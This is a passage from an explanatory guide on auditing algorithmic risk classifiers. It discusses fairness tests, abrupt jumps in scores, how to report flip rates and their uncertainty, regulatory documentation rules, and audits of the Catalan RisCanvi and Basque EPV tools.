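The usefulness of the condition depends on the distance *d*, and someone has to decide which facts *d* should include. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 Americans about 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. One group of participants saw only the criminal histories, and the other three also saw the defendants' race, age group or sex.

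| Information shown | Share of ratings that called the different results fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the traits, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of age. Participants rated the different results as fair more than half the time, even when they saw only the criminal histories. They may have thought that a small difference, such as one more conviction, justified a different result, or they may not have considered the pairs as similar as the researchers did.

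Participants who mentioned race in their written explanations usually said it should not matter. Those who mentioned age often used it to justify the different ratings, for example by arguing that a younger person is less mature. When asked which facts a model should use, 91.5 percent chose criminal history, 35.5 percent age, 17.5 percent sex and 6 percent race.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a measure of similarity should include age and sex but not race. They base this mainly on legal and policy arguments, not on the fairness ratings. They argue that if the measure included race, two defendants who differed only in race might not count as similar, and the test could then miss a model that rated them differently.

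### Are abrupt jumps unfair?

Bambauer and colleagues argue that a jump is a reason to look closer but is not always a fault. They describe five causes, using an imaginary bank that issues credit cards:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A cut-off in the output | An applicant barely qualifies for a card, and would not with $1 less in income |
| A cut-off in an input | The model records only whether income is at least $50,000, so $1 less cuts the credit limit from $5,011.50 to $11.50 |
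| A steep curve inside the model | A small change in the weighted sum of inputs causes a large change in the limit |
| Overfitting | The bank has social media data only for wealthy clients, so the model adds $1,000 to the limit for each follower |
| A real pattern | Owners of red cars have much lower limits, and nobody knows why |

Overfitting means that a model has learned chance patterns in its training data that do not hold for other people. Jumps caused by overfitting are generally considered flaws, and developers routinely try to remove them.

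Jumps that reflect real differences in risk are harder to judge. Americans generally qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65. A lender's model may rate poorer borrowers just under that age as riskier than those just over it, because a medical crisis could leave them unable to pay. The same rule could affect borrowers in their forties, who may have to stop working to care for a parent if the parent is 63 but not if the parent is 66. An auditor might see that predicted risk jumps with the age of a borrower's parents without seeing why.

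Smoothing a real jump makes predictions less accurate and can shift costs from some people to others. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers aged 65 or younger default, compared with 4 percent of older borrowers. A model that replaces the jump with a straight line from age 60 to 70 would predict 7.6 percent for a 64-year-old and 6.4 percent for a 66-year-old. If interest rates follow the predictions, the older borrower pays too much and the younger one too little. Some jumps also benefit disadvantaged groups by giving deserving members better scores than a simpler model would.

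The argument against real jumps is that treatment should be proportional. Bambauer and colleagues trace one version to Aristotle, who held that people should be treated in proportion to their relevant characteristics. Another version is based on what people deserve. If one employee is 5 percent more productive than another, a 20 percent difference in pay seems wrong. American employment guidance includes a similar example, in which a worker from a racial minority earns $8,000 less than the most similar white colleague, although differences in experience and performance explain at most $3,000. The gap counts as presumptive evidence of discrimination unless the employer can explain it.

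Bambauer and colleagues make three replies:

- A jump can still put people in the right order, with better treatment for those who have better predicted outcomes. Requiring equal steps is a further demand that needs its own justification.
- A difference may look trivial only because nobody yet understands why it matters. Doctors use some biological markers to predict illness before anyone can explain the link, and waiting for an explanation could cost lives.
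- Arguments about what people deserve apply only to things they can control, which excludes age.

They still accept proportionality as one value among several. They also see other reasons to avoid jumps. People can exploit jumps by changing a minor detail, and a model in which any small choice might matter can make people anxious about everything they do.

This defence does not cover the jump in the Ohio tool. The Medicare example involves a sudden change in risk, but nothing suggests that a defendant's risk changes suddenly between 2 points and 3. The Ohio jump comes from sorting a gradual score into levels. For such cases, Bambauer and colleagues suggest a different remedy, making the response more gradual. A court could choose between release, release with monitoring, bail of varying amounts, and detention, instead of only release or detention.

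### What to do after finding a jump

Bambauer and colleagues recommend investigating a jump before removing it, as long as this does not cost too much. Their proposal amounts to the following steps:

1. Smooth out the jump in a simulation and measure how much the prediction errors change.
2. Check which groups the changes in error affect. If the organisation has no data on race or sex, it can make estimates from published statistics.
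3. Look for a cause, including laws or business practices outside the model that someone could change.
4. Decide whether to keep the jump, weighing accuracy against discrimination, proportionality, simplicity and the risk that people will exploit it.

One proposed test is to smooth out the jump in a simulation and check whether accuracy falls, using either the training data or data gathered since. If the model is overfitted, smoothing would appear to reduce accuracy on the training data even if the jump was an error. A safer test uses cases the model has never seen and compares actual outcomes just above and just below the jump. If there are too few such cases to tell, the auditor should report the cause of the jump as unknown.

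An organisation that can't investigate straight away could smooth jumps by default, although this would remove real patterns along with the errors.

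## Reporting the changes

After the tests and searches, the auditor has to reduce a long list of scores and levels from before and after each change to a few figures. The same result can look large or trivial depending on which figures the auditor chooses.

### What to divide by

Suppose a change in one input raises a person's predicted risk from 2 to 3 percent. The absolute change is 1 percentage point. The relative change, which is the absolute change divided by the baseline, is 50 percent. Both are correct, but "50 percent more risk" could also describe a rise from 40 to 60 percent. A report should therefore give the baseline and both figures, as in "from 2 to 3 percent, a rise of 1 percentage point, or 50 percent."

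The size of a relative change depends on its direction and on which outcome the auditor reports. If the predicted risk of reoffending rises from 2 to 3 percent, the relative increase is 50 percent, but a fall from 3 to 2 percent is a relative decrease of 33 percent because the baseline is 3. The rise from 2 to 3 percent also lowers the predicted chance of not reoffending from 98 to 97 percent, a relative decrease of about 1 percent.

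Scores close to zero, like those of young children in the Danish child-protection model, distort both individual relative changes and their averages. One more notification in the past 90 days raises every child's score by the same amount, but the relative change is 31 percent for the 12-year-old in the worked example, 471 percent for a four-year-old with no history and about −2,460 percent for a three-year-old with no history. The average of the three is about −650 percent.

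The auditor can report the change in score and can also safely divide it by the standard deviation of all the baseline scores, because that standard deviation is the same for everyone and is never negative.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Many classifiers convert a sum into a probability *p* with the same formula as Amsterdam's Smart Check. These are logistic models, and the sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An input that adds 0.1 to the log-odds has the same effect on everyone by that measure, but not on the probability scale:

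| Baseline probability | New probability | Percentage points | Relative change | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.21% | +0.21 | +10.3% | +10.5% |
| 50% | 52.50% | +2.50 | +5.0% | +10.5% |
| 90% | 90.86% | +0.86 | +1.0% | +10.5% |

A small change *δ* in the log-odds changes the probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*, which is largest when *p* is 50 percent. The relative change in probability is about (1 − *p*)*δ*, which is largest for people at low risk. The report has to name the scale it uses, because an auditor could truthfully say that the same input matters equally for everyone (in log-odds), most for people near 50 percent (in probability), or most for people at low risk (in relative change).

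Flip rates are the same whether risk is expressed in log-odds or probabilities. Converting log-odds to probabilities keeps all the cases in the same order, so a case crosses a cut-off on one scale exactly when it crosses the matching cut-off on the other.

### Levels are not amounts

Percentage changes are invalid for risk levels, even when the levels are numbered. A child who moves from level 2 to level 3 does not have 50 percent more risk. If the developers had numbered the levels from 0 to 9, the same child would have moved from 1 to 2, an apparent rise of 100 percent, and if they had used letters, it would be impossible to calculate a percentage.

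Averages of levels are also hard to interpret, because levels can differ in width, as they do in the Danish model. An average rise of 0.3 levels could mean that 30 percent of children moved up one level or that 10 percent moved up three. It is better to count how many cases moved, how far and from which level.

### A minimum report

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge or repeat a test. The right-hand column contains **invented data** for an imaginary welfare office that investigates everyone classified as high risk.

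| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.60 |
| Baseline cases | 1,000 cases, drawn at random from last year's 40,000 |
| Perturbation and direction | Recorded income 10 percent lower, all else unchanged |
| Change in score | Median +0.004, largest fall −0.09, largest rise +0.34 |
| Flip rate | Up 4.8 percent (48 cases), down 1.3 percent (13 cases) |
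| Results by group | Under 30: 32 of 400 up, 5 down. Aged 30 or over: 16 of 600 up, 8 down |
| Different decisions | 24 cases: 20 people newly investigated, 4 no longer investigated |

The report also needs a table of old levels against new ones. This one uses the same invented data:

| Old level | New level: low | New level: medium | New level: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 570 | 28 | 2 | 600 |
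| Medium | 9 | 273 | 18 | 300 |
| High | 0 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Total | 579 | 305 | 116 | 1,000 |

The high level gained 20 people and lost 4, but the totals would show only the net increase of 16. The median change in score is tiny, yet two people jumped from low to high. An auditor should look at those two files individually, as with the cases found in any search for abrupt jumps.

Flip rates also depend on the denominator. The 48 upward flips are 4.8 percent of all cases, but 5.3 percent of the 900 cases that were not already at the high level and so could move up. Either figure is acceptable if the report states which denominator it uses.

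Only 24 of the 61 flips would change what the office does, because a move between low and medium has no consequences here. That count holds only if staff follow the levels, which the Allegheny hotline staff often did not.

In the invented data, people under 30 move to a higher risk level about three times as often as older people (8.0 versus 2.7 percent). Either the classifier responds more strongly to their income, or more of them have scores just below a cut-off. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by also reporting each group's median change in score and the share of its cases near a cut-off.

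A 10 percent rise in income needs separate results from a fall, because the two may not have equal and opposite effects where the score follows a curve or changes in steps as income changes.

### How certain a flip rate is

A flip rate from a sample is an estimate, so it has a margin of error. The 61 flips in 1,000 cases give a rate of 6.1 percent, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points by the formula given earlier. The gap between the two age groups in upward flips is 5.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.4 to 8.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

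The simple formula works poorly when there are few flips. The Wilson interval suits small counts better, and for the 13 downward flips it runs from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. When there are no flips, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved that flips never happen.

For zero flips, the auditor can reuse the calculation from Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness audits, with a random sample of people in place of random changes to one person's file. At an error rate of 5 percent, the highest flip rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with no flips in *n* cases is

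*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no flips in 300 cases, the true flip rate could still be about 1 percent by the statistical rule of three, which would be 400 people in a caseload of 40,000. With no flips in a subgroup of 40, the rate could be as high as 7 percent.

The rule applies only to random samples and to the changes that the auditor tested. Related cases also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. If 300 children come from 100 families and siblings always flip together, the sample contains only 100 independent results, and the upper limit is 3 percent.

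An auditor who runs the whole caseload has no sampling error for that caseload, though next year's cases may be different.

### An example from lung cancer research

*Structured Proxy Features for Multimodal NSCLC Survival Prediction from Pretreatment CT* (Nguyen, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity test with several measures side by side. The model ranks lung cancer patients by their risk of death, using a CT scan from before treatment and facts such as age and cancer stage. Part of the model simulates a tumour growing on a three-dimensional grid. Two coefficients control the simulation for each patient. *α* sets how fast the tumour spreads, and *β* sets how readily its core dies.

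The researchers raised and lowered each coefficient by 10 and 20 percent, first separately and then together, which made twelve scenarios. Each time they reran the simulation for the test patients, fed the results through the rest of the model and recorded four things:

- the average size of the change in risk score, ignoring its direction
- the rank correlation between old and new scores, which is 1 if the patients stay in the same order
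- the share of patients who moved between the high-risk and low-risk categories
- the change in the C-index, a measure of discrimination: the share of comparable pairs of patients whom the model puts in the right order

The table gives the results for separate changes. The numbers of patients follow from the percentages and the 130 people in the test set.

| Change | Average score change | Rank correlation | Changed category | Change in C-index |
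|---|---|---|---|---|
| *α* +10% | 0.091 | 0.997 | 2.3% (3 patients) | −0.003 |
| *α* −10% | 0.073 | 0.997 | 3.8% (5) | −0.004 |
| *α* +20% | 0.184 | 0.989 | 6.2% (8) | −0.007 |
| *α* −20% | 0.135 | 0.989 | 7.7% (10) | −0.001 |
| *β* +10% | 0.024 | 0.998 | 2.3% (3) | −0.002 |
| *β* −10% | 0.023 | 0.999 | 2.3% (3) | −0.001 |
| *β* +20% | 0.030 | 0.998 | 3.1% (4) | −0.003 |
| *β* −20% | 0.025 | 0.999 | 1.5% (2) | −0.002 |

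Changing both coefficients together gave results close to those for *α* alone.

Reporting all four measures is useful because a change can look large on one and small on another. Lowering *α* by 20 percent moved ten patients to the other category, as many as any scenario did, but the C-index hardly fell. A reader who saw only the drop in the C-index would have thought this one of the mildest changes. The rank correlations are all close to 1, but they cannot detect a shift shared by all patients. If every score rose by the same amount, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though patients just below a fixed cut-off would cross it.

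Raising *α* moved the scores further than lowering it did, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to faster growth compounding over the simulation. Category changes were more common when *α* fell, and the researchers suggest that patients near the cut-off are more sensitive to reductions. The evidence for this is weak, since ten patients changed category when *α* fell and eight when it rose. The Wilson interval for ten out of 130 patients is about 4 to 14 percent.

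The table has one figure for category changes, so a reader cannot tell how many patients went from low to high risk. The score changes need a stated scale. If the scores are log-hazards, as in the paper's formula for this type of model, a change of 0.184 multiplies a patient's risk of death at any given moment by about 1.2. On the 0 to 1 scale that the paper uses when it combines two models, the same change would be almost a fifth of the range.

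The cut-off in this study is a median, so readers of a report also need to know whether the auditor recalculated it after each change. If so, every patient who moved up would have pushed another one down, and the number of category changes would always be even. The odd numbers in the table suggest that the cut-off stayed fixed.

Patients whose scans failed to load kept their original simulation results. Counting them as unaffected makes the model look more stable than it is, so a report should include the number of these patients.

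None of the twelve scenarios changed a fact about a patient. The model calculates *α* from the texture of the tumour on the scan, using two constants that are the same for every patient, and raising *α* by 10 percent is equivalent to raising both constants by 10 percent. Open Risk Manual's *Sensitivity Analysis* distinguishes such parameters, which normally stay constant while a model is in use, from inputs such as client data, which vary. The lung-cancer test covers only parameters, so it does not show what would happen if a clerk entered the wrong age or a doctor outlined the tumour slightly differently. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test other outlines.

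### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed documentation requirements, but they do not apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article does not specify a test or threshold, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

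The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the developer's technical documentation must contain. The items closest to a sensitivity report are:

- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions
- the testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
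- the degree of accuracy for specific groups

A developer could meet these requirements without giving a flip rate, a table of old and new levels or a count of changed decisions, so an auditor who wants those figures has to ask for them. Outside auditors may not see the file, since it is meant for national authorities and the bodies that certify systems.

An amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 sets the current dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office could therefore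 use an existing classifier for over three more years before these rules require any robustness documentation. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified documentation form.

The technical standard that should fill in the details is also unfinished. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft.

In the meantime, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published non-binding guidance that comes closer to a sensitivity test. In its example, the developer of a system that helps police detect false crime reports selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5 percent of the words in each, and compares the system's results before and after. Random word changes can alter a report's meaning, so some of the changed results may be correct. If false reports are rarer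 than true ones in practice, the developer also has to weight the two groups accordingly before reporting how often results change overall.

AESIA also recommends documenting how to interpret each robustness metric, the ranges of inputs and outputs, and the lowest acceptable values. It advises developers to update this documentation after retraining or any other relevant change to the model. Updates are especially important for sensitivity reports because a new version can have different cut-offs as well as different weights.

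### What American bank guidance asks for

American bank regulators ask for much less. Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, validation includes documenting a model's design, construction and developmental testing. The guidance says adequate documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, but it does not list what a test report should contain. If a bank customises a vendor's model, sound practice includes documenting and justifying the adjustments.

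The guidance is not binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI, simple arithmetic, or fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

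The same overhaul withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank that wants its validators to report flip rates for a credit score now has to require this in its own policy.

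## What the results show about reliability

A reader who sees a low flip rate in an audit may conclude that the classifier is reliable. But a classifier can be reliable in at least four ways, and a sensitivity test measures only stability:

| Property | What the auditor compares | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under input changes | One case before and after a change | The classifier |
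| Agreement between assessors | Two people's ratings of the same case | Cases that two people rated independently |
| Agreement between equally good models | Several accurate models' predictions for the same person | Past cases with outcomes, to train the models |
| Correctness | Predictions and what happened later | Outcomes |

If a prison service rated everyone low risk, no input change would alter a level and any two assessors would agree on every prisoner, but the ratings would be useless. They could still look fairly accurate. Of the 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019, 29 percent went back for a crime they committed within five years, so a low rating would have been right for the other 71 percent.

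These figures come from *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, in which Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo study RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. On the same 1,881 people, RisCanvi was right 71.5 percent of the time and missed 84 percent of those who reoffended. (AlgorithmWatch's article on RisCanvi gave a sensitivity of 77 percent, probably because that figure treats medium ratings as predictions of reoffending.)

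High sensitivity is not always a fault. In the researchers' full dataset, half of the people released before the age of 30 reoffended, compared with 36 percent of those released at 30 or older. A tool that reacts strongly to age is responding to a real difference, but outcome data are needed to check whether it reacts by the right amount.

Measuring agreement between assessors requires a separate experiment. Police in the Basque Country use a 20-item scale, the EPV, to estimate the risk that a man will seriously injure or kill his partner. *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja* (Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues, 2010) reports a test in which two officers independently rated 72 cases. The correlation between their scores was 0.73, and the rank correlation between their risk levels was 0.62. Neither figure would show whether one officer consistently scored higher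 than the other. If one always gave 2 points more, their scores would have a correlation of 1, yet the officers would assign many men different risk levels.

### How likely a recording error is to change the level

A classifier's sensitivity to an input makes its ratings unreliable only if that input could plausibly be wrong. Suppose the errors in one input follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *τ*. If the score changes by *b* for each unit of the input, and the correct score is a distance *m* from a cut-off, the chance that an error carries the case past that cut-off is

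P = Φ(−*m* / (|*b*|*τ*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The chance depends on the product of *b* and *τ*, so an input with twice the effect and half the error is no more dangerous. If several inputs of a linear score have independent errors, √(Σ *bᵢ*²*τᵢ*²) takes the place of |*b*|*τ*.

The Basque scale is a real example, because the disagreement between officers indicates how large their combined errors are. In the original version, each "yes" added one point, and a score of 10 or more meant high risk. The published figures for 450 men imply that their scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the correlation of 0.73 holds for these men too, officers' errors account for 27 percent of the variance, so the standard deviation of the errors is 3.5 × √0.27, or about 1.8 points.

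Take a man whose correct score, the average that many officers would give him, is 8. Scores are whole numbers, so we can place the cut-off at 9.5, which is 1.5 points away:

P = Φ(−1.5/1.8) ≈ 20 percent

About one officer in five would therefore rate him high risk by mistake. For a man whose correct score is 4, the chance is about 0.1 percent. These figures leave out any mistake that both officers would make, for example because a frightened victim tells neither of them about a threat.

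In the Danish child-protection model, age had the higher elasticity for the 12-year-old in the worked example, and the child was only 52 days from the next level. But Danish authorities can take a date of birth from the population register, where errors are rare, so a clerk is unlikely to cause a wrong level by misrecording the age. The level will still change as the child grows older.

Notifications are easier to miscount. If two neighbours report the same incident, one clerk may record two notifications where another records one. Errors in a count are not normally distributed, so the auditor has to add up the probabilities of the errors that would change the level. Adding or removing one notification moves this child two levels. If clerks miscounted by one notification in 3 percent of such files, those children would get the wrong level.

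An auditor can rank inputs by how many wrong risk levels their errors are likely to cause. To do this, the auditor needs an estimate of the error in each input and the score's sensitivity to that input.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even with perfect records, a person's risk level can depend on which of several equally good models the developers chose. To find out how often this happens, Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's current training set.

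Each record contains the tool's 43 inputs from the person's last assessment before release. Identifying who reoffended was harder because people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. The researchers wrote rules to distinguish these cases from reoffending and refined them with specialists from the Catalan justice department until the results matched the specialists' own.

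The researchers then trained simple models that give each input a whole number of points. No input could have negative points, and the inputs were coded so that higher values meant higher risk, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. They then searched for other models whose error was within one percentage point of that of the best model they found, and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten searches from different starting points produced 78 models, any of which would have been a plausible choice.

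For one person, the measure of agreement is the share of all pairs of models that make the same prediction. If *r* out of *K* models predict reoffending, it is

1 − *r*(*K* − *r*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

The share of model pairs that make the same prediction for a person is 100 percent if all 78 models agree and 49 percent if they split evenly. The average for the people released in 2019 was 91 percent.

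If two models are each wrong about 35 percent of people, but never about the same people, they agree on only 30 percent of people. For 78 such models, the researchers' formula gives a minimum average agreement of about 54 percent. The actual models agreed much more often than that because they tended to make mistakes about the same people.

All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of people. For the more than 500 others, the prediction depended on the model. Most of these people were close to the boundary between the two predictions.

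The 91 percent figure applies to the models these searches found, and other acceptable models might disagree more. It also covers only one type of model in one prison system. Previous studies often found more disagreement on other data, including the COMPAS records.

### What a test of one model cannot detect

To find disagreement between models, an auditor has to keep a person's inputs the same and change the model.

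Testing how one model responds to input changes does not show whether the developers could have chosen an equally accurate model that rates the same person differently. Suppose model A gives 3 points for being under 30 and 1 point for having no job, and model B reverses these points. Both rate people with 2 or more points as high risk, and both are equally accurate across the caseload. A 25-year-old with a job scores 3 under model A, which is high risk, and 1 under model B, which is low risk. An auditor who tests only model A will find that losing the job leaves the rating at high and that turning 30 lowers it to low, but will not find that model B already rates this person low risk.

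The Catalan models also weighted the same inputs very differently, even though their predictions mostly agreed, so a one-at-a-time test could rank the inputs differently for each model.

Disagreement between models was concentrated among people near the boundary, so a small margin is a clue that models may disagree about a person. An auditor with one model can find such people and treat their predictions as doubtful, but needs other models to check whether the predictions actually differ.

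### Giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo propose resolving these disagreements by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. When there are only two possible predictions, this means predicting reoffending only if every model does. The table shows the results for people released in 2019.

| Method | Right overall | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
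|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| One new model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

The policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than one new model, but missed about 80 more who reoffended. It was also slightly more accurate than combining the models or choosing one at random, when accuracy was calculated separately for people who did and did not reoffend and then averaged.

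Part of this success may come from the training data. The researchers could not confirm that people released from 2015 to 2018 had gone five years without reoffending by the test year, so for those years they included only people who had already reoffended. As a result, about 55 percent of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29 percent of the test cases, which would lead a model to overpredict reoffending. Taking the lowest score corrects for some of this, but raising a single model's cut-off might too.

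The case for the policy is also legal and moral. A score that is too high harms the prisoner, who usually does not see the formula and cannot show that an equally good model would have produced a lower score. Spanish law treats the assessment as a judgement of probability, and the researchers argue that doubts should be resolved in the prisoner's favour. They accept that this reduces public safety, and they limit the argument to punitive decisions. The argument would not transfer easily to child protection, where a low score could leave a child without help.

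### Two audits of RisCanvi

Two outside audits of RisCanvi appeared in 2024. *Automating (In)Justice* describes an "adversarial" audit by Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on prisoners and reoffending. The data covered 3,600 people released in 2015 and were the only public set available, according to Desmarais in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*.

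Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair enough. It reported that prisoners often did not know about their rating, that professionals did not fully understand how the tool worked, and that staff changed the tool's result in less than 5 percent of cases. It also found what it called arbitrary correlations between risk factors. These correlations are weak evidence about the formula because Eticas compared real prisoners instead of running altered cases.

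The other auditor, the Spanish firm Dribia, had justice department data from 2015 to 2020. Desmarais reports that Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But RisCanvi failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend, and it underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. Dribia recommended a new system with different risk factors or, failing that, an evaluation of the existing models.

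Singh and Castillo describe the same audit less favourably. They cite it as showing that the tool missed a high proportion of reoffenders and wrongly flagged Spanish and foreign prisoners at significantly different rates. The two accounts could reflect different views of how large a difference must be to be serious. In the researchers' own test, the rate of wrongful flags differed by up to 7.5 percentage points between groups, which is large for a tool that wrongly flagged only 5.2 percent of people overall.

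The Catalan justice department had not replied to Desmarais by the time the article appeared. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the University of Barcelona professor who led RisCanvi's development, responded that the tool had changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas' data, and that in 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending. He also said officials can adjust the points system to release more or fewer people. If so, an audit needs to record those settings as well as the formula.

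### The dispute over the Basque scale

The developers of the Basque partner-violence scale also objected that critics had tested an old version. In *Judging the algorithm*, Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024) warned that the scale misses more than half of severe cases. García Marcos, a judge, had received the scale's scores in court.

Their figure comes from the data behind the original scale, which covered 1,081 men reported to the police in 2005 and 2006. Of the 269 men whose violence the police had classed as severe, the scale rated 129 as high risk and missed the other 140, or 52 percent. It also rated 151 of the remaining 812 men as high risk. Overall, it classified 73.1 percent of the men correctly, while rating none of them as high risk would have classified 75.1 percent correctly.

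Loinaz (2025), in *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country*, replied that these results came from a pilot version, not the revised scale published in 2010 or the system police have used since May 2013. Loinaz also objected that the critics ignored the current weights and cut-offs, relied on the experience of a single professional, and assumed, contrary to research, that a judge's opinion is better than a tool. Loinaz co-authored the 2010 revision and so has a stake in the dispute.

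The objection about versions is sound. The revision kept the same 20 items but gave 3 points for each of eleven, 2 points for each of six and 1 point for each of three. It also changed the cut-offs, as COP's *EPV R*, a review of the test from Spain's psychologists' association, confirms. The same answers can therefore produce different levels:

| Items answered "yes" | Original version | 2010 version |
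|---|---|---|
| Eight 3-point items | 8 points, moderate | 24 points, high |
| One 3-point item, all six 2-point items and all three 1-point items | 10 points, high | 18 points, moderate |

The levels changed again later. In AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, a chief inspector describes four levels, with scores above 18 counting as high and above 24 as severe. A score of 20 was moderate in the 2010 version but is high under these cut-offs. A flip rate or missed-case rate measured on one version may therefore not hold for another, even if the questions are identical.

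This does not prove that the current version is accurate. Echeburúa and colleagues set the new weights by how closely each item correlated with the total score, which does not show whether the scale predicts later violence. The original figures do not show this either, because "severe" described what a man had already done when his partner reported him. So the critics' 52 percent is not the share of women whom the scale failed to protect from a later attack.

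The chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that no victim under the force's protection had been murdered since 2011. This doesn't establish whether the scale is reliable, because protection may have prevented some attacks that the scale predicted, and women it rated low risk may have received little protection. Twenty women were murdered in the region between 2011 and 2020, and the official statistics don't show whether they had police protection.

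Some of the critics' other objections still apply because the items are the same. Officers must decide whether a man's jealousy is "very intense" and, under the first item, whether he or the victim is foreign. The chief inspector explained that the first item covers people from a non-Western culture, so someone from France would not count. An auditor testing this item should include cases where two officers could reasonably disagree.

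Missing answers are another problem. The researchers in the 2010 study excluded 1,412 incomplete forms, which left 450 complete ones. The revised version accepts a form with at least 12 answers, including six of the eleven most heavily weighted items, and uses tables to estimate the rest. If five of those eleven answers are missing, a man with 12 points from the other six gets 21, and a man with 15 points gets 27, so one more "yes" adds 6 points instead of 3. Valdivia and colleagues point out that judges are not told how many answers are missing, so they cannot know when a score depends heavily on a few answers.

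The critics also describe a woman whom the tool rated as low risk although her former husband had stalked her and their daughter. They argue that the tool did not take stalking into account. Its third item does ask about recent harassment or a breach of a restraining order, but in the 2010 version a "yes" adds only 2 of a possible 48 points. That answer alone leaves the score far below the 10 points needed for moderate risk. The problem in such a case could be the item's weight, which an auditor would find by testing the current formula.

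Auditors should state which version of the classifier they tested and whether it is still in use. If the classifier's owner will provide only an old version, auditors can still publish the results as findings about that version. An owner who objects that the classifier has since changed should provide the current weights and cut-offs so that others can repeat the test.

### Questioning the assumptions as well as the inputs

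Sensitivity analysis usually takes the model's purpose and design as given. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) describe a broader approach in *Sensitivity auditing* that also examines the assumptions behind a model, the interests it serves and how its owners present its results. They developed it for models that inform public policy, where people may disagree about what to model as well as how.

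The approach has seven rules. The right-hand column below applies each one to a risk classifier.

| Rule | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Whether hundreds of inputs make the score more accurate or only more impressive |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | Whether the outcome in the training data is the harm that the agency wants to prevent |
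| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Whether the owner overstates or understates the uncertainty in the score |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Whether developers tested debatable choices before using the classifier |
| Aim for transparency | Whether outsiders can get the formula, cut-offs and test results |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Whether the classifier serves the people it affects, including those likely to lose out |
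| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Whether the tests varied inputs together as well as one at a time |

Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rules to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Its organisers report the statistical error in each country's score. But some countries have excluded more than the organisers' limit of 5 percent of pupils, and less capable pupils are more likely to miss the test. A country's rank could therefore be much less certain than the published error suggests. PISA also rests on the assumption that one international standard can measure the skills pupils need in every country, and changing a pupil's answers would not test that assumption.

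Applying these rules takes judgement, so two auditors could disagree about whether a model serves the right purpose. But an auditor can test many design choices as precisely as inputs, by changing the choice, retraining the model if necessary, and counting how many people get a different risk level.

### How design choices changed who was flagged in Allegheny County

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, did this with Allegheny County's hotline tool. Its *The Devil is in the Details* reports that the county supplied the weights for several versions, records of calls from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, and three months of live data from 2021. This allowed the auditors to rerun and retrain the model. They focused on the version in use when they received the data in July 2021. The county had replaced that version by the time they published.

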